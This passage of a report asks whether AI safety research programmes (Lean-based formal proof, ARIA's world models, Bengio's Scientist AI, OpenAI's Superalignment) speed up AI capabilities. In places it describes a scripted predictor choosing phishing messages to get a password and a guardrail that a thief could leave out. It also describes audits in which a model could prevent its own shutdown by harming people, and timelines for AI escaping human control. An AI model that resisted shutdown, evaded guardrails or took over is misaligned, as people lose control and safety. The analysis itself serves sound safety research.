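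The part of the thesis most relevant to capabilities is its call for faster proof checking. Today's proof assistants were designed for people, who think for minutes between steps. ARIA wants a checker that runs many checks in parallel and sits close to the AI model, so that the model can propose a step and get the result almost immediately. Security teams' agents could then write proofs faster. An AI company could use the same checker in the training loop described above, where slow checks limit how many attempts a model can learn from.

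### Who built the theorem provers?

AI companies could already train models on proofs before ARIA had produced anything. In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a language model to write formal proofs, then improved it by training it on its own proofs that a checker had accepted. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the best-known system, AlphaProof, in July 2024. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove a very large number of statements in Lean, much as DeepMind's earlier programs learned chess by playing against themselves.

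Most of the money since then has come from technology companies. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund finances, has published a series of provers. ByteDance, Kuaishou and the food-delivery company Meituan have also built provers, and Meituan's appeared in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026). The French AI company Mistral released a Lean model called Leanstral in March 2026. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) lists it under the subtitle "Open-source foundation for trustworthy vibe-coding". Vibe-coding means having an AI write software from a loose description, so Mistral evidently sees a market for checked code. Harmonic, an American start-up working on the same problem, has raised more than $200 million, well over twice the budget of ARIA's programme.

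Universities have contributed as well, though still with help from companies. A team led by Princeton developed Goedel-Prover-V2 from Qwen3-32B, a general model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

The companies did rely on one important contribution from formal verification, the Lean proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and volunteers have since built a library of more than 200,000 theorems that models now learn from. Philanthropists who wanted to support mathematics later paid for some of Lean's development. This work on reliable software and mathematics sped up AI theorem proving, probably by years, but AI safety funders had little to do with it.

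ARIA's contribution looks small beside this. Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning work because others were about to do it. The open tools are harder to replace, since few companies are trying to build a common language for modelling power grids, software and medical devices. But that language is the least useful part for training a model to reason. A faster checker would matter more, and companies have already built some. The Chinese company Moonshot AI and its partners, who built the 2025 system Kimina-Prover, published a server that runs many Lean checks at once.

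ARIA's examples of verified firewalls and security protocols could still be valuable as training tasks. If AI companies have used up most of the easy mathematics, they'll want problems from other fields. But they can write such tasks themselves, or pay others to, so the programme probably saves them some effort and a little time.

### Formal proof in late 2026

Formal proof has moved well beyond competition problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. It supplies Lean proofs for many of them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that the results include a proof of one special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. OpenAI says results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

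The release shows how useful a proof checker has become. Mathematicians would need years to referee 722 papers, and Lean can quickly check which proofs are valid, although they still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the paper. But Lean can check a proof regardless of how the model learned to write it, so the manuscripts are poor evidence that training on Lean made the model better at mathematics.

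General models have also become good at formal proof without specialised training. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* seems to suggest the opposite, because it found that general models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than specialised provers, and concluded that formal proof doesn't readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability. However, general models can do much better when they have access to Lean and can keep trying. A 2026 system called Numina-Lean-Agent set up Claude Opus 4.5 this way, and its developers reported that it proved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard exam for American and Canadian undergraduates.

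Reasoning ability seems to transfer easily from general models to formal proof. In 2025, Liang and colleagues had a general model suggest intermediate steps for olympiad problems and a specialised prover check them. They planned to have the prover assemble the final proof too, but it tended to ignore the steps and start from scratch, so they switched to general models, which used the steps better. The combined system solved five post-2000 olympiad problems that no open prover was known to have solved.

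### Does practice at formal proof help with anything else?

Gains that carry over from formal proofs to ordinary reasoning matter more for capability spillover than gains in the other direction. If training on Lean made a model better at ordinary reasoning, a better Lean toolkit would help AI companies with almost everything they do. Most of the few experiments on this question find that specialised training on proofs makes a model worse at other tasks.

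Liang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter prover and the model it was built from on competition problems written in ordinary language. The original model solved 83.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard collection, while the prover solved 78.7%. The prover also did worse on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition for American school students.

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin et al., 2026) reports a much larger loss. After Goedel-Prover-V2 trained on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, the share of miniF2F problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 14% to 84%. But its accuracy at calling other software, such as a weather service or a calendar, fell from 89.4% to nearly zero, even when it was instructed to use the software.

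Chung and colleagues then tried to bring the lost skill back using only Lean. They wanted examples of a model searching Lean's library for a useful theorem and using it in a proof, which neither model could produce alone. The original model searched well, but Lean accepted fewer than 1% of its proofs, and the prover no longer searched at all. So they kept the original model's searches and had the prover write the proofs, and Lean accepted 21% of them.

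A hundred of these examples were enough to restore the prover's accuracy at calling software of all kinds to 83.8%, although the only software in the examples was the Lean search. The prover also solved 48 of the 186 undergraduate mathematics problems in ProofNet, up from 40.

This is the clearest evidence that training on Lean can affect a general skill. But the prover recovered an ability the original model already had, and it finished slightly below where it started. An AI company wouldn't gain anything by repeating the experiment, because its general models haven't lost the skill.

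Skills seem to carry over between different kinds of formal mathematics. *OptProver* (2026) took an existing prover and trained it further on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option under constraints. The prover then solved 31 ProofNet problems at the first attempt, up from 21, and did no worse on miniF2F.

Practice on formal mathematics may not even help models much with formal proofs about software, which would be its most natural use. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models could write a program from a specification and prove that the program meets it. They succeeded 82.2% of the time in Dafny (a language built for verified programs), 44.2% in Verus (a similar tool for Rust) and 26.8% in Lean. The paper suggests that Lean's score is low mostly because models have practised on mathematics instead of code. The models may also have done worse in Lean because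 it automates less of the proving than Dafny, and because they could see what was left to prove only five times per task.

These experiments are weak evidence of what would happen at a leading AI company, because most of them took a finished model and trained it almost entirely on proofs, which tends to push out other skills. A company would more likely mix proofs with coding, conversation and other training, and the model might then keep its other abilities and gain something from the proofs. A good test would train two copies of the same general model with the same computing power, replace some of one copy's usual reasoning tasks with Lean proofs, and compare the two on ordinary mathematics and programming. None of these experiments did that. As of March 2025, *FANS* (2025) noted that few studies, if any, had used Lean to improve models' mathematics in ordinary language.

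Proof checkers can improve a language model's ordinary answers without extra training. In 2024, Jin Peng Zhou and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each school maths problem, translate them into a formal language and keep those that a proof assistant could verify. On one set of problems, this method picked the right answer more than 12% more often than choosing the most common answer did. The method only chooses among answers the model can already produce, and it is limited to problems that can be stated formally.

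AI companies' choices are further evidence against a large effect. Google DeepMind used Lean for the 2024 olympiad, but a year later its Gemini model reached a gold-medal score with solutions written in ordinary language, as did an OpenAI model. In November 2025 DeepSeek, which had built some of the best Lean provers, published a mathematics model trained on another language model's grades of its written proofs. If Lean were a much better way to teach general reasoning, we would expect the companies with the most experience of it to rely on it more. They may still use it in ways they haven't published, so this evidence is only moderate.

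The programme could also speed up AI without making models better at reasoning. According to Ammann's thesis, AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it. If checking is what limits the use of AI-written code, faster verification would let AI companies use more of it in their own laboratories. They would probably gain less than a bank or a power company, because a proof needs a specification. An engineer can specify that a firewall must never let through an unauthorised message, but nobody knows how to specify that a change to a training run will produce a more capable model. Researchers would still have to test the change.

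## Do world models built for safety also make AI more capable?

A proof that an AI controller won't cause a blackout depends on a model of the power grid, and somebody could use the same model to design a better controller. The same worry applies to any world model built for safety, because anyone who can predict the results of actions can also pick the action with the best results. The argument is sound, but there is little evidence that this has happened or that it would matter much compared with what companies already do.

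### Why a safety proof needs a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general approach behind ARIA's gatekeeper, in which a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification and a world model. Without the world model, the verifier could check only the system's output, such as whether a recommended dose is below 50 milligrams, and not what the dose does to the patient.

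Because the model may be inaccurate, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest assuming a small chance that it is wrong at each step. Suppose a warehouse model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong each minute, and a verifier uses it to prove that a robot won't hit anyone. The proof then supports a 90% chance of safety over 100 minutes (0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times), but only 37% over 1,000 minutes. Verifying long plans therefore requires extremely accurate models, and an AI system would need the same accuracy to carry out long plans of its own.

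Dalrymple and colleagues use this connection to answer critics who think the world is too complicated to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, so if AI can become that dangerous, accurate enough models must be possible. This reply is reasonable, but it also implies that a safety team with such a model would have much of what a dangerous system needs.

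"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 1, just above having no model, is a trained simulator that nobody can look inside. Level 3 is a set of cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires a proof that the model agrees with the basic laws of physics.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would be a human-level AI. They suggest listing what a person might do and requiring the safety proof to hold for every possibility. A self-driving car's model might allow a pedestrian to wait, cross or turn back, without predicting which, and the car would have to be safe in all three cases. The car would be more cautious, but the model would be of little use to anyone trying to manipulate pedestrians. So at least one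 choice made for safety also reduces the spillover into capabilities.

### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid building agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system is dangerous in the way people fear only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that is intelligent but has no goals and can only answer questions with probabilities. It could help human scientists, advise on whether superintelligent AI can be made safe, and block other AI systems' harmful actions.

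The Scientist AI has two parts. Its world model generates theories that might explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose an AI agent is about to switch off a pump for maintenance. One theory has a weight of 70% and implies a 1% chance of flooding a street. Another has a weight of 30% and implies a 20% chance. The weighted average is 6.7%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would stop the agent. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would put the risk at 1% and let the agent go ahead.

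### How a predictor becomes a planner

A person can turn a system like this into an agent with very little extra work. Suppose a fraudster wants an office worker to reveal a password.

1. The fraudster writes three possible messages, perhaps after asking the predictor what an experienced fraudster would write.
2. For each one, the fraudster asks how likely the worker is to reveal the password after reading it. The answers are 2%, 5% and 11%.
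3. The fraudster sends the third message.
4. The worker replies, and the fraudster adds the reply to the next question and starts again.

The predictor does not have the goal of getting the password, and it would also answer a security team that asked which message the worker was most likely to report. But a short program could run the fraudster's steps automatically, and the program and the predictor together would be an agent that chooses the action that makes the goal most likely, given everything that has happened so far. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that someone could create such an agent by asking the Scientist AI what to do to achieve a goal, such as building a new weapon, and feeding back what happened after each action.

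Planning several steps ahead is harder. Ten options at each of five steps make 100,000 possible plans, and a real task may have hundreds of steps. With a good predictor, the user can avoid searching through them all by asking what a person who reached the goal would probably have done first. Yoshua Bengio's team recently argued, according to a summary on his website, that the predictor can honestly predict agents, their actions and the consequences without being an agent. If it can do that, it can describe an expert's plan to someone who wants to follow it.

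Even so, a perfect world model is not enough to plan well. The rules of Go fit on a page and specify exactly how each move changes the board. People have known them for centuries, but no program beat a top professional until 2016, when AlphaGo did so using large neural networks and a great deal of computing power. Bengio and colleagues cite Go as a success for world models, because AlphaGo's developers could use the rules to generate endless practice games. They note that world models have generally worked less well when a system had to learn the model rather than being given it.

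Planning with a learned world model is hard partly because the planner tends to choose plans that depend on the model's mistakes. If a robot's model wrongly treats a glass door as an open doorway, a search for the shortest route will probably lead through the glass. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to estimate its own uncertainty, so that it would give some weight to the possibility that the door is shut. This is a safety feature, but it would also remove this obstacle to planning, so it is one of the more plausible ways the project could help AI companies.

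Bengio and colleagues argue that their design also needs much less real-world data than today's language models, because the world model can generate practice examples for the inference machine. Developers could then keep improving the system by adding computing power, even with no new data. If they are right, every AI company would want the method, whatever its views on safety. The claim remains unproven, because researchers have tried the underlying techniques only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

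### Would the safeguards prevent it?

Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards. The training objective would never depend on events in the real world, so the predictor could gain nothing by influencing them. The predictor would keep no memory from one question to the next. Users could also ask about an imaginary world in which nobody reads the answer. This prevents the predictor from favouring forecasts that make themselves come true, as when a forecast that a bank will fail causes a run on the bank. Finally, a second copy of the Scientist AI would estimate the harm from each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

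The first three safeguards are meant to stop the predictor from developing its own goals. They wouldn't stop the fraudster, whose program keeps the goal and the memory outside the predictor. Only the second copy would stop the fraudster, and only while the operator leaves it switched on. Someone who stole the model, or built another from the published method, could leave out the second copy.

Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures won't be enough and also call for laws and treaties. Bengio worries that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons" (Fortune, 2026). This is part of why LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build the Scientist AI, has recruited a prominent board.

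LawZero bases its work on the idea that a system can understand the world without preferring that it turn out one way or another. This seems right in principle. But people can then give such a system a goal, which is easier than building the understanding, since the goal can be as short as "Get the password."

### Capable agents already contain world models

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough variety of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. An outsider could reconstruct that knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

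For example, suppose a button sometimes turns on a light. An experimenter offers an agent two goals, "the light comes on at most 40 times in 100 presses" and "the light comes on more than 40 times", and the agent must commit to one with its first move. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. The experimenter repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 40 and finds that the agent switches from the second goal to the first at about 30. The agent must therefore have learned that the button works about 30% of the time, although nobody asked it for a probability.

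The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. Richens and colleagues proved that

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where p is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For p = 30% and 101 steps, a perfect agent's choices give the probability to within 6.5 percentage points. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible one, the limit is 9.2 points. With 10,001 steps, the perfect agent's limit falls to 0.65 points. Even a mediocre agent must know a lot about the world if it can handle very long tasks.

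The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action, because they can perform perfectly without having learned any of these probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its environment, which is rarely true outside games. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

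The theorem derives a world model from a capable agent, whereas the worry about spillover is that a world model would help someone build a capable agent. To do that, they would still need a goal, a way to act, and enough computing power to search for good plans. Richens and colleagues do think that an accurate world model can be used to find good actions for any well-defined goal, but that claim comes from long-established work on planning, not from their proof. They also caution that the proof shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

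The theorem is more useful for judging how replaceable a safety project's world model is. If agents can't become very capable without learning how the world works, companies that train better agents will get world models along the way, and the safety project's model will add less to what they have. Richens and colleagues suggest that safety researchers could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check plans, so capabilities work might help safety. They also think their result strengthens the case for building agents around an explicit world model, and AI companies could follow that advice.

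### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* put its initial funding at $30 million, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* at $40 million. The Globe and Mail reported in February 2026 that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support it, with more than $100 million under discussion.

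Its main published result in 2026 is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero announced in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper describes a predictor that learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If its training data includes an advertisement for a pill that supposedly cures colds, the predictor should learn that a seller made this claim and consider why. Training would reward the predictor for explaining the data well and never for what happens after people read its answers.

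The paper then gives a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it toward that. This is an argument about a design, not a test of a working system, and how reassuring it is should depend on whether engineers can meet the conditions at full scale.

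LawZero has also moved closer to agents. In its design, separate code that people can audit would search the web or use other tools, and a guardrail would withhold risky answers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. LawZero would be turning a predictor into a planner deliberately and with protections. If this works, only part of the gain in ability would be spillover, because LawZero intends the rest. But a company could copy the agent and drop the protections.

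The plan also depends on AI companies or governments taking up the work. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero can't afford to train such a system, so it intends to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. A partial success would probably be a convincing demonstration on a smaller model. Companies could then use the method to make better predictors while the guardrail was still too weak to supervise anything important.

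Critics mentioned in Wiblin's introduction think the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies are moving so fast and are so expensive to match. If they are right, most of the spillover would also come too late. The exception is the claimed reduction in data needs, which might still be useful to a company that is far ahead in other ways.

### Have AI companies borrowed from this work?

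Companies also build world models, but the term covers very different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models that predict an environment's next state, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Most commercial ones are neural networks that learn from video, games or recordings of robots.

| | Explicit models (Dalrymple and colleagues) | Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Commercial world models |
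|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Equations and rules for a particular system | Cause-and-effect theories, each with a probability | A neural network's learned numbers |
| How people check it | Experts audit the model itself | Users ask for the reasons behind an answer | Engineers compare its predictions with what happens |
| Main purpose | Proving that an AI system stays within limits | Answering questions and blocking harmful actions | Generating scenes, training agents and planning |
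| Progress by late 2026 | Open tools under development | A design and a mathematical safety argument | Working systems |

Commercial developers took the step from predicting to planning before either safety proposal existed. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the course of board games and Atari games without being given the rules, and used its predictions to choose moves. In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, a robot arm using V-JEPA 2 predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and makes the one whose outcome is closest to the picture. The fraudster chooses emails in the same way. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced two months later, generates scenes that a person or an AI agent can move around in.

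ARIA's explicit models have little in common with these systems. In the programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann compares the goal to the relational databases behind SQL, the standard language for looking up company records. AI agents would store, combine and query large mathematical models in one common format, and a monitor could warn the operator when real events stopped matching the model. Such a model could still help with planning. For example, engineers with a verified model of a power grid could search it for a cheaper way to run the grid. That would give them a better grid controller, a narrow and probably welcome gain, but a company making a video model would have no use for it.

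The Scientist AI is a more likely source of spillover because it would also be a large neural network that learns from general data. But companies could already learn about its main training technique, generative flow networks, without a safety project. Bengio's group began publishing the technique in 2021, and an early use was designing molecules.

This is the least supported of the moonshot cases, because none of the work described here documents a commercial world model that borrowed from either safety proposal. RLHF can be traced from a safety paper to a product, and companies train models on proofs from formal verification, but for world models there is only an argument about what could happen. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no company borrowed from the proposals, since both are recent and companies often keep their training methods private. A stronger reason to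 expect the speed-up to be small is that companies already had predictors, agents and ways to combine them.

That could change if LawZero showed that its method needs only, say, a tenth of the data to learn as much as an ordinary language model. Companies would then have a commercial reason to adopt the training method but not the guardrail.

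## Does automating alignment research also automate AI development?

Automated alignment research overlaps with capabilities more than the other moonshots do, because an AI system that can do it has to be good at AI research. An AI company could use such a system directly to build better AI, whereas it would first have to work out how to apply a discovery about the brain. But companies already had strong commercial reasons to automate AI research, so the safety projects that tried it have probably sped up AI only a little so far. Some safety researchers now want to improve skills that they think companies have neglected, which could speed up AI more.

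### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team's goal, according to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Like Christiano, OpenAI expected RLHF to stop working once AI was much smarter than the people judging it.

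OpenAI's first step was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. It would then run that system on a vast scale to work out how to align smarter ones. To check whether they could trust the system, the researchers planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the model. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them.

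OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. An even split would have given the team 5% of that amount each year. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the team's share in the fourth year would have been about 0.6% of the company's total.

The team apparently received much less computing power than OpenAI had promised. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. A later *New Yorker* report, cited by Tech Brew, put the share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

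Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired, reported that John Schulman would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. He left three months later. Fortune (2024) lists him among the departing researchers, along with Collin Burns, the lead author of the team's best-known paper.

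That paper, published in December 2023, tested whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise superintelligence. The researchers had a small model label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and GPT-4 would get 90% if it trained on correct answers. If GPT-4 gets 84% after training on the flawed labels, it has recovered 80% of the gap between those scores ((84 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.8). The best method recovered nearly that much on language tasks, but the approach worked much less well for teaching a model to judge chatbot answers.

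A method like this would help people supervise an AI system smarter than themselves, and it would also help a company get good results from cheap, unreliable labels. Another of Leike's projects had a commercial use sooner. In June 2024, OpenAI published work on a model that points out bugs in ChatGPT's code, and said it was starting to give similar models to the people who rate answers for RLHF. These models help raters catch mistakes they would have missed, and also make ChatGPT better at programming.

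### How much of the work is the same?

Alignment researchers spend most of their day on the same kinds of tasks as other AI researchers. To find out whether a chatbot admits its mistakes less often to impatient users, a researcher might write test conversations, run them, fix a bug, retrain the chatbot on different examples and plot the results. An AI system that could do all this could also test whether a new training method raises a model's math scores.

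In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of work. One is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as running experiments and looking at the results. The other is specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would help people supervise AI better, or how to make progress on understanding what happens inside a model. He expected the AI field to automate the engineering anyway and saw his team's job as automating the rest.

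A project that automates only the engineering part of research could help capabilities more than alignment. Suppose engineering takes up 80% of an alignment researcher's time and 90% of a capabilities researcher's time, and AI starts doing it instantly. The alignment researcher then works five times as fast and the capabilities researcher ten times as fast. These percentages are invented, and the speedups would be equal if both researchers spent the same share of their time on engineering. But alignment is the less settled field, so its researchers probably spend more of their time deciding what to study.

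Capabilities results are also easier to check. Researchers can see whether a new training method raises the test score, whereas an alignment method can look good on today's models and fail on smarter ones. Leike has argued that judging research is still far easier than doing it. His example was NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet two committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77% of their decisions. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have agreed 62.5% of the time.

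### OpenAI's answer to the objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the team but worried that its plan was "capabilities in disguise", whether or not anyone intended that. He wrote in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) that a human-level alignment researcher would also be a human-level capabilities researcher.

Seven months before the team's launch, Leike raised the same objection to his own approach in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He accepted that automating most of his work would require a general-purpose machine learning researcher, which could then rapidly speed up AI development, but he gave four reasons to go ahead anyway.

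He thought other people would automate machine learning research as soon as they could, whatever alignment researchers did. Mowshowitz replied that this was a reason for deep pessimism. If automation is coming anyway, a safety project that works on it speeds up AI development only a little, but alignment research may still not keep up.

Leike also expected automation to make it easier to move resources into alignment. Alignment was short of skilled people in 2022, and a company can't produce them on demand, but it can reassign chips. Asking for more chips is also easier than asking colleagues to stop work they are excited about. Mowshowitz doubted that companies would choose to move enough resources. He argued that a company that builds very capable AI first gets most of the benefit but bears only a small part of the harm if something goes wrong.

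What happened to Superalignment supports Mowshowitz's view. Leike had a public promise of chips and a cofounder as co-leader, but Kahn's sources say he still couldn't get the chips. After resigning, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

In the 2023 interview, Leike added that if automation helped both fields equally, alignment would gain more because it is smaller. Whether that is true depends on what "equally" means. Suppose a company has 30 alignment researchers and 100 capabilities researchers. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the company has the equivalent of 300 and 1,000, and the ratio is unchanged. If the company instead gives each group 1,000 AI researchers, the totals are nearly even, at 1,030 and 1,100. Leike's conclusion follows easily in the second case, but the company has to choose to divide its AI researchers that way.

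His third reason was that researchers could concentrate on tasks that help alignment more than capabilities, such as sorting out the field's basic concepts. Mowshowitz agreed that this was possible but thought nobody could guarantee it.

Finally, Leike noted that AI had improved mainly because of more computing power. In the trends he cited, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled every 3.4 months, while research halved the amount needed for a given result every 16 months. Together these make about 4.3 doublings a year, 3.5 from computing power and 0.75 from research. If automation doubled the speed of research, the total would rise to about 5, and AI would progress about 18% faster.

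Leike didn't put much weight on this because he wasn't sure the trend would last, and he was right to be cautious. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that computing power was growing four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the amount needed about threefold a year. At those rates, doubling the speed of research would make AI progress about 42% faster.

He also told Filan that safety researchers would have a few months to use an automated researcher before anyone could build a much better model with its help, because a large training run takes that long. This argument has weakened since, because companies now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning on an existing model, which they can repeat without training a new model from scratch.

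### Did OpenAI's later targets come from the safety team?

In October 2025, OpenAI said it wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it said it had reached the first target. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and decide what to study. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

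The plan looks a lot like Superalignment's, which began with building an automated researcher. OpenAI also moved the team's staff and work into its other research groups, so some of their experience may have been useful. But no public account traces the new targets to the safety team, and most of the evidence suggests they arose separately. Sutskever and Leike had left 17 months before OpenAI announced the targets. The targets also cover AI research in general, whereas the safety team had hoped to automate the parts specific to alignment. Jakub Pachocki, who presented the targets alongside Sam Altman, had led the development of GPT-4.

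The idea is also much older than OpenAI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines. Any company with a good coding assistant would think of using it on its own research, and OpenAI's competitors have done so.

Superalignment's work continues most clearly at Anthropic, where Leike moved in May 2024. His team there still aims to build an automated alignment researcher that people can trust.

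### What automated researchers were doing by 2026

Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, describes how much of his team's work Claude had taken over. The team's researchers wrote most of their code by hand at the start of 2025, but Claude wrote almost all of it by the end of the year. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly on its own and did most of the reading of model transcripts, which researchers check for signs of bad behaviour. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff rather than lose these tools.

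The team also used Claude to test other models. One AI system puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another judges what the model does. Leike says Anthropic's models improved a lot on these audits over six months in 2025, and simple changes to their training were very effective. In August 2026, Anthropic went further and published a study in which automated researchers worked on mitigating ten alignment failures.

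This helps safety, but mostly on problems people can already define and measure. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on supervising tasks where good work is hard to recognise, and by his account it made little progress. He still thinks automation can go a long way, since researchers spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions that need good taste. But those decisions can matter a great deal, because a researcher who picks the wrong problem in an afternoon may waste the next three months even if her experiments run quickly.

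A commenter on Leike's essay also worried that copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may agree on a wrong answer. Human scientists can catch one another's errors because they work in separate groups and make different mistakes. The commenter added that the whole process requires small judgements, from how to organise the code to which results to plot, so people couldn't check only a few steps. Using models from several companies would help, though those models learn from much of the same text.

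The same systems also speed up ordinary AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they may be off. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did all of that work instantly. People would still do the other 74%, so research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

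Little of this speed-up seems to come from a safety project. Companies sell coding assistants to millions of programmers and would have used them in their own laboratories even if Superalignment had never existed. But the figures show that a general assistant good enough to help alignment researchers can already help everyone else at the company. Leike writes that AI research has begun to automate itself, and that there may not be much time to work out how to align superintelligence.

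### Should safety researchers improve the skills that alignment needs?

If companies will automate the engineering anyway, safety researchers could try to improve the skills that companies neglect. The main candidate is conceptual reasoning, or reasoning about questions that have no answer key. For example, an alignment researcher may need to judge well whether an AI system is being dishonest when it leaves something out of its explanation to protect another user's privacy, and a test can't settle that.

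In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued for making AI capable of taking over all safety work earlier relative to when it gains more dangerous abilities. They say AI must be trustworthy, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions to do that work. They think it is safer to hand the work to a less capable system, so they want these skills to arrive early. They accept that some general speed-up may be unavoidable.

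Suppose AI would become able to escape human control in January 2030 and able to do safety work on its own in June 2030, five months too late. A project on conceptual reasoning might bring the ability to do safety work forward by nine months, to September 2029, and the ability to escape forward by two months, to November 2029. AI could then do safety work two months before it could escape human control, although everyone else would have two months less to prepare. But if the project brought both abilities forward by nine months, the ability to do safety work would still come five months too late, and everyone would have nine months less to prepare.

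Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, similarly suggested improving AI's grasp of strategy, since a system that understood the dangers of rapid self-improvement might help people arrange a pause. He warned that a misaligned system could use the same skill to take over more easily. A project housed at Redwood aims to measure conceptual reasoning in existing models and find ways to get more of it out of them.

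In July 2026, a critic on LessWrong argued that this kind of work is a bad bet, mainly because the missing skills that hold back alignment research also hold back capabilities research. Today's systems are unreliable on tasks without a checkable answer, and they weigh evidence poorly. A capabilities researcher deciding which of twenty failed experiments to try again needs the same judgement as an alignment researcher. The critic accepts that philosophical skill may help alignment more, but doubts that anyone can improve it without also improving reasoning about messy problems in general.

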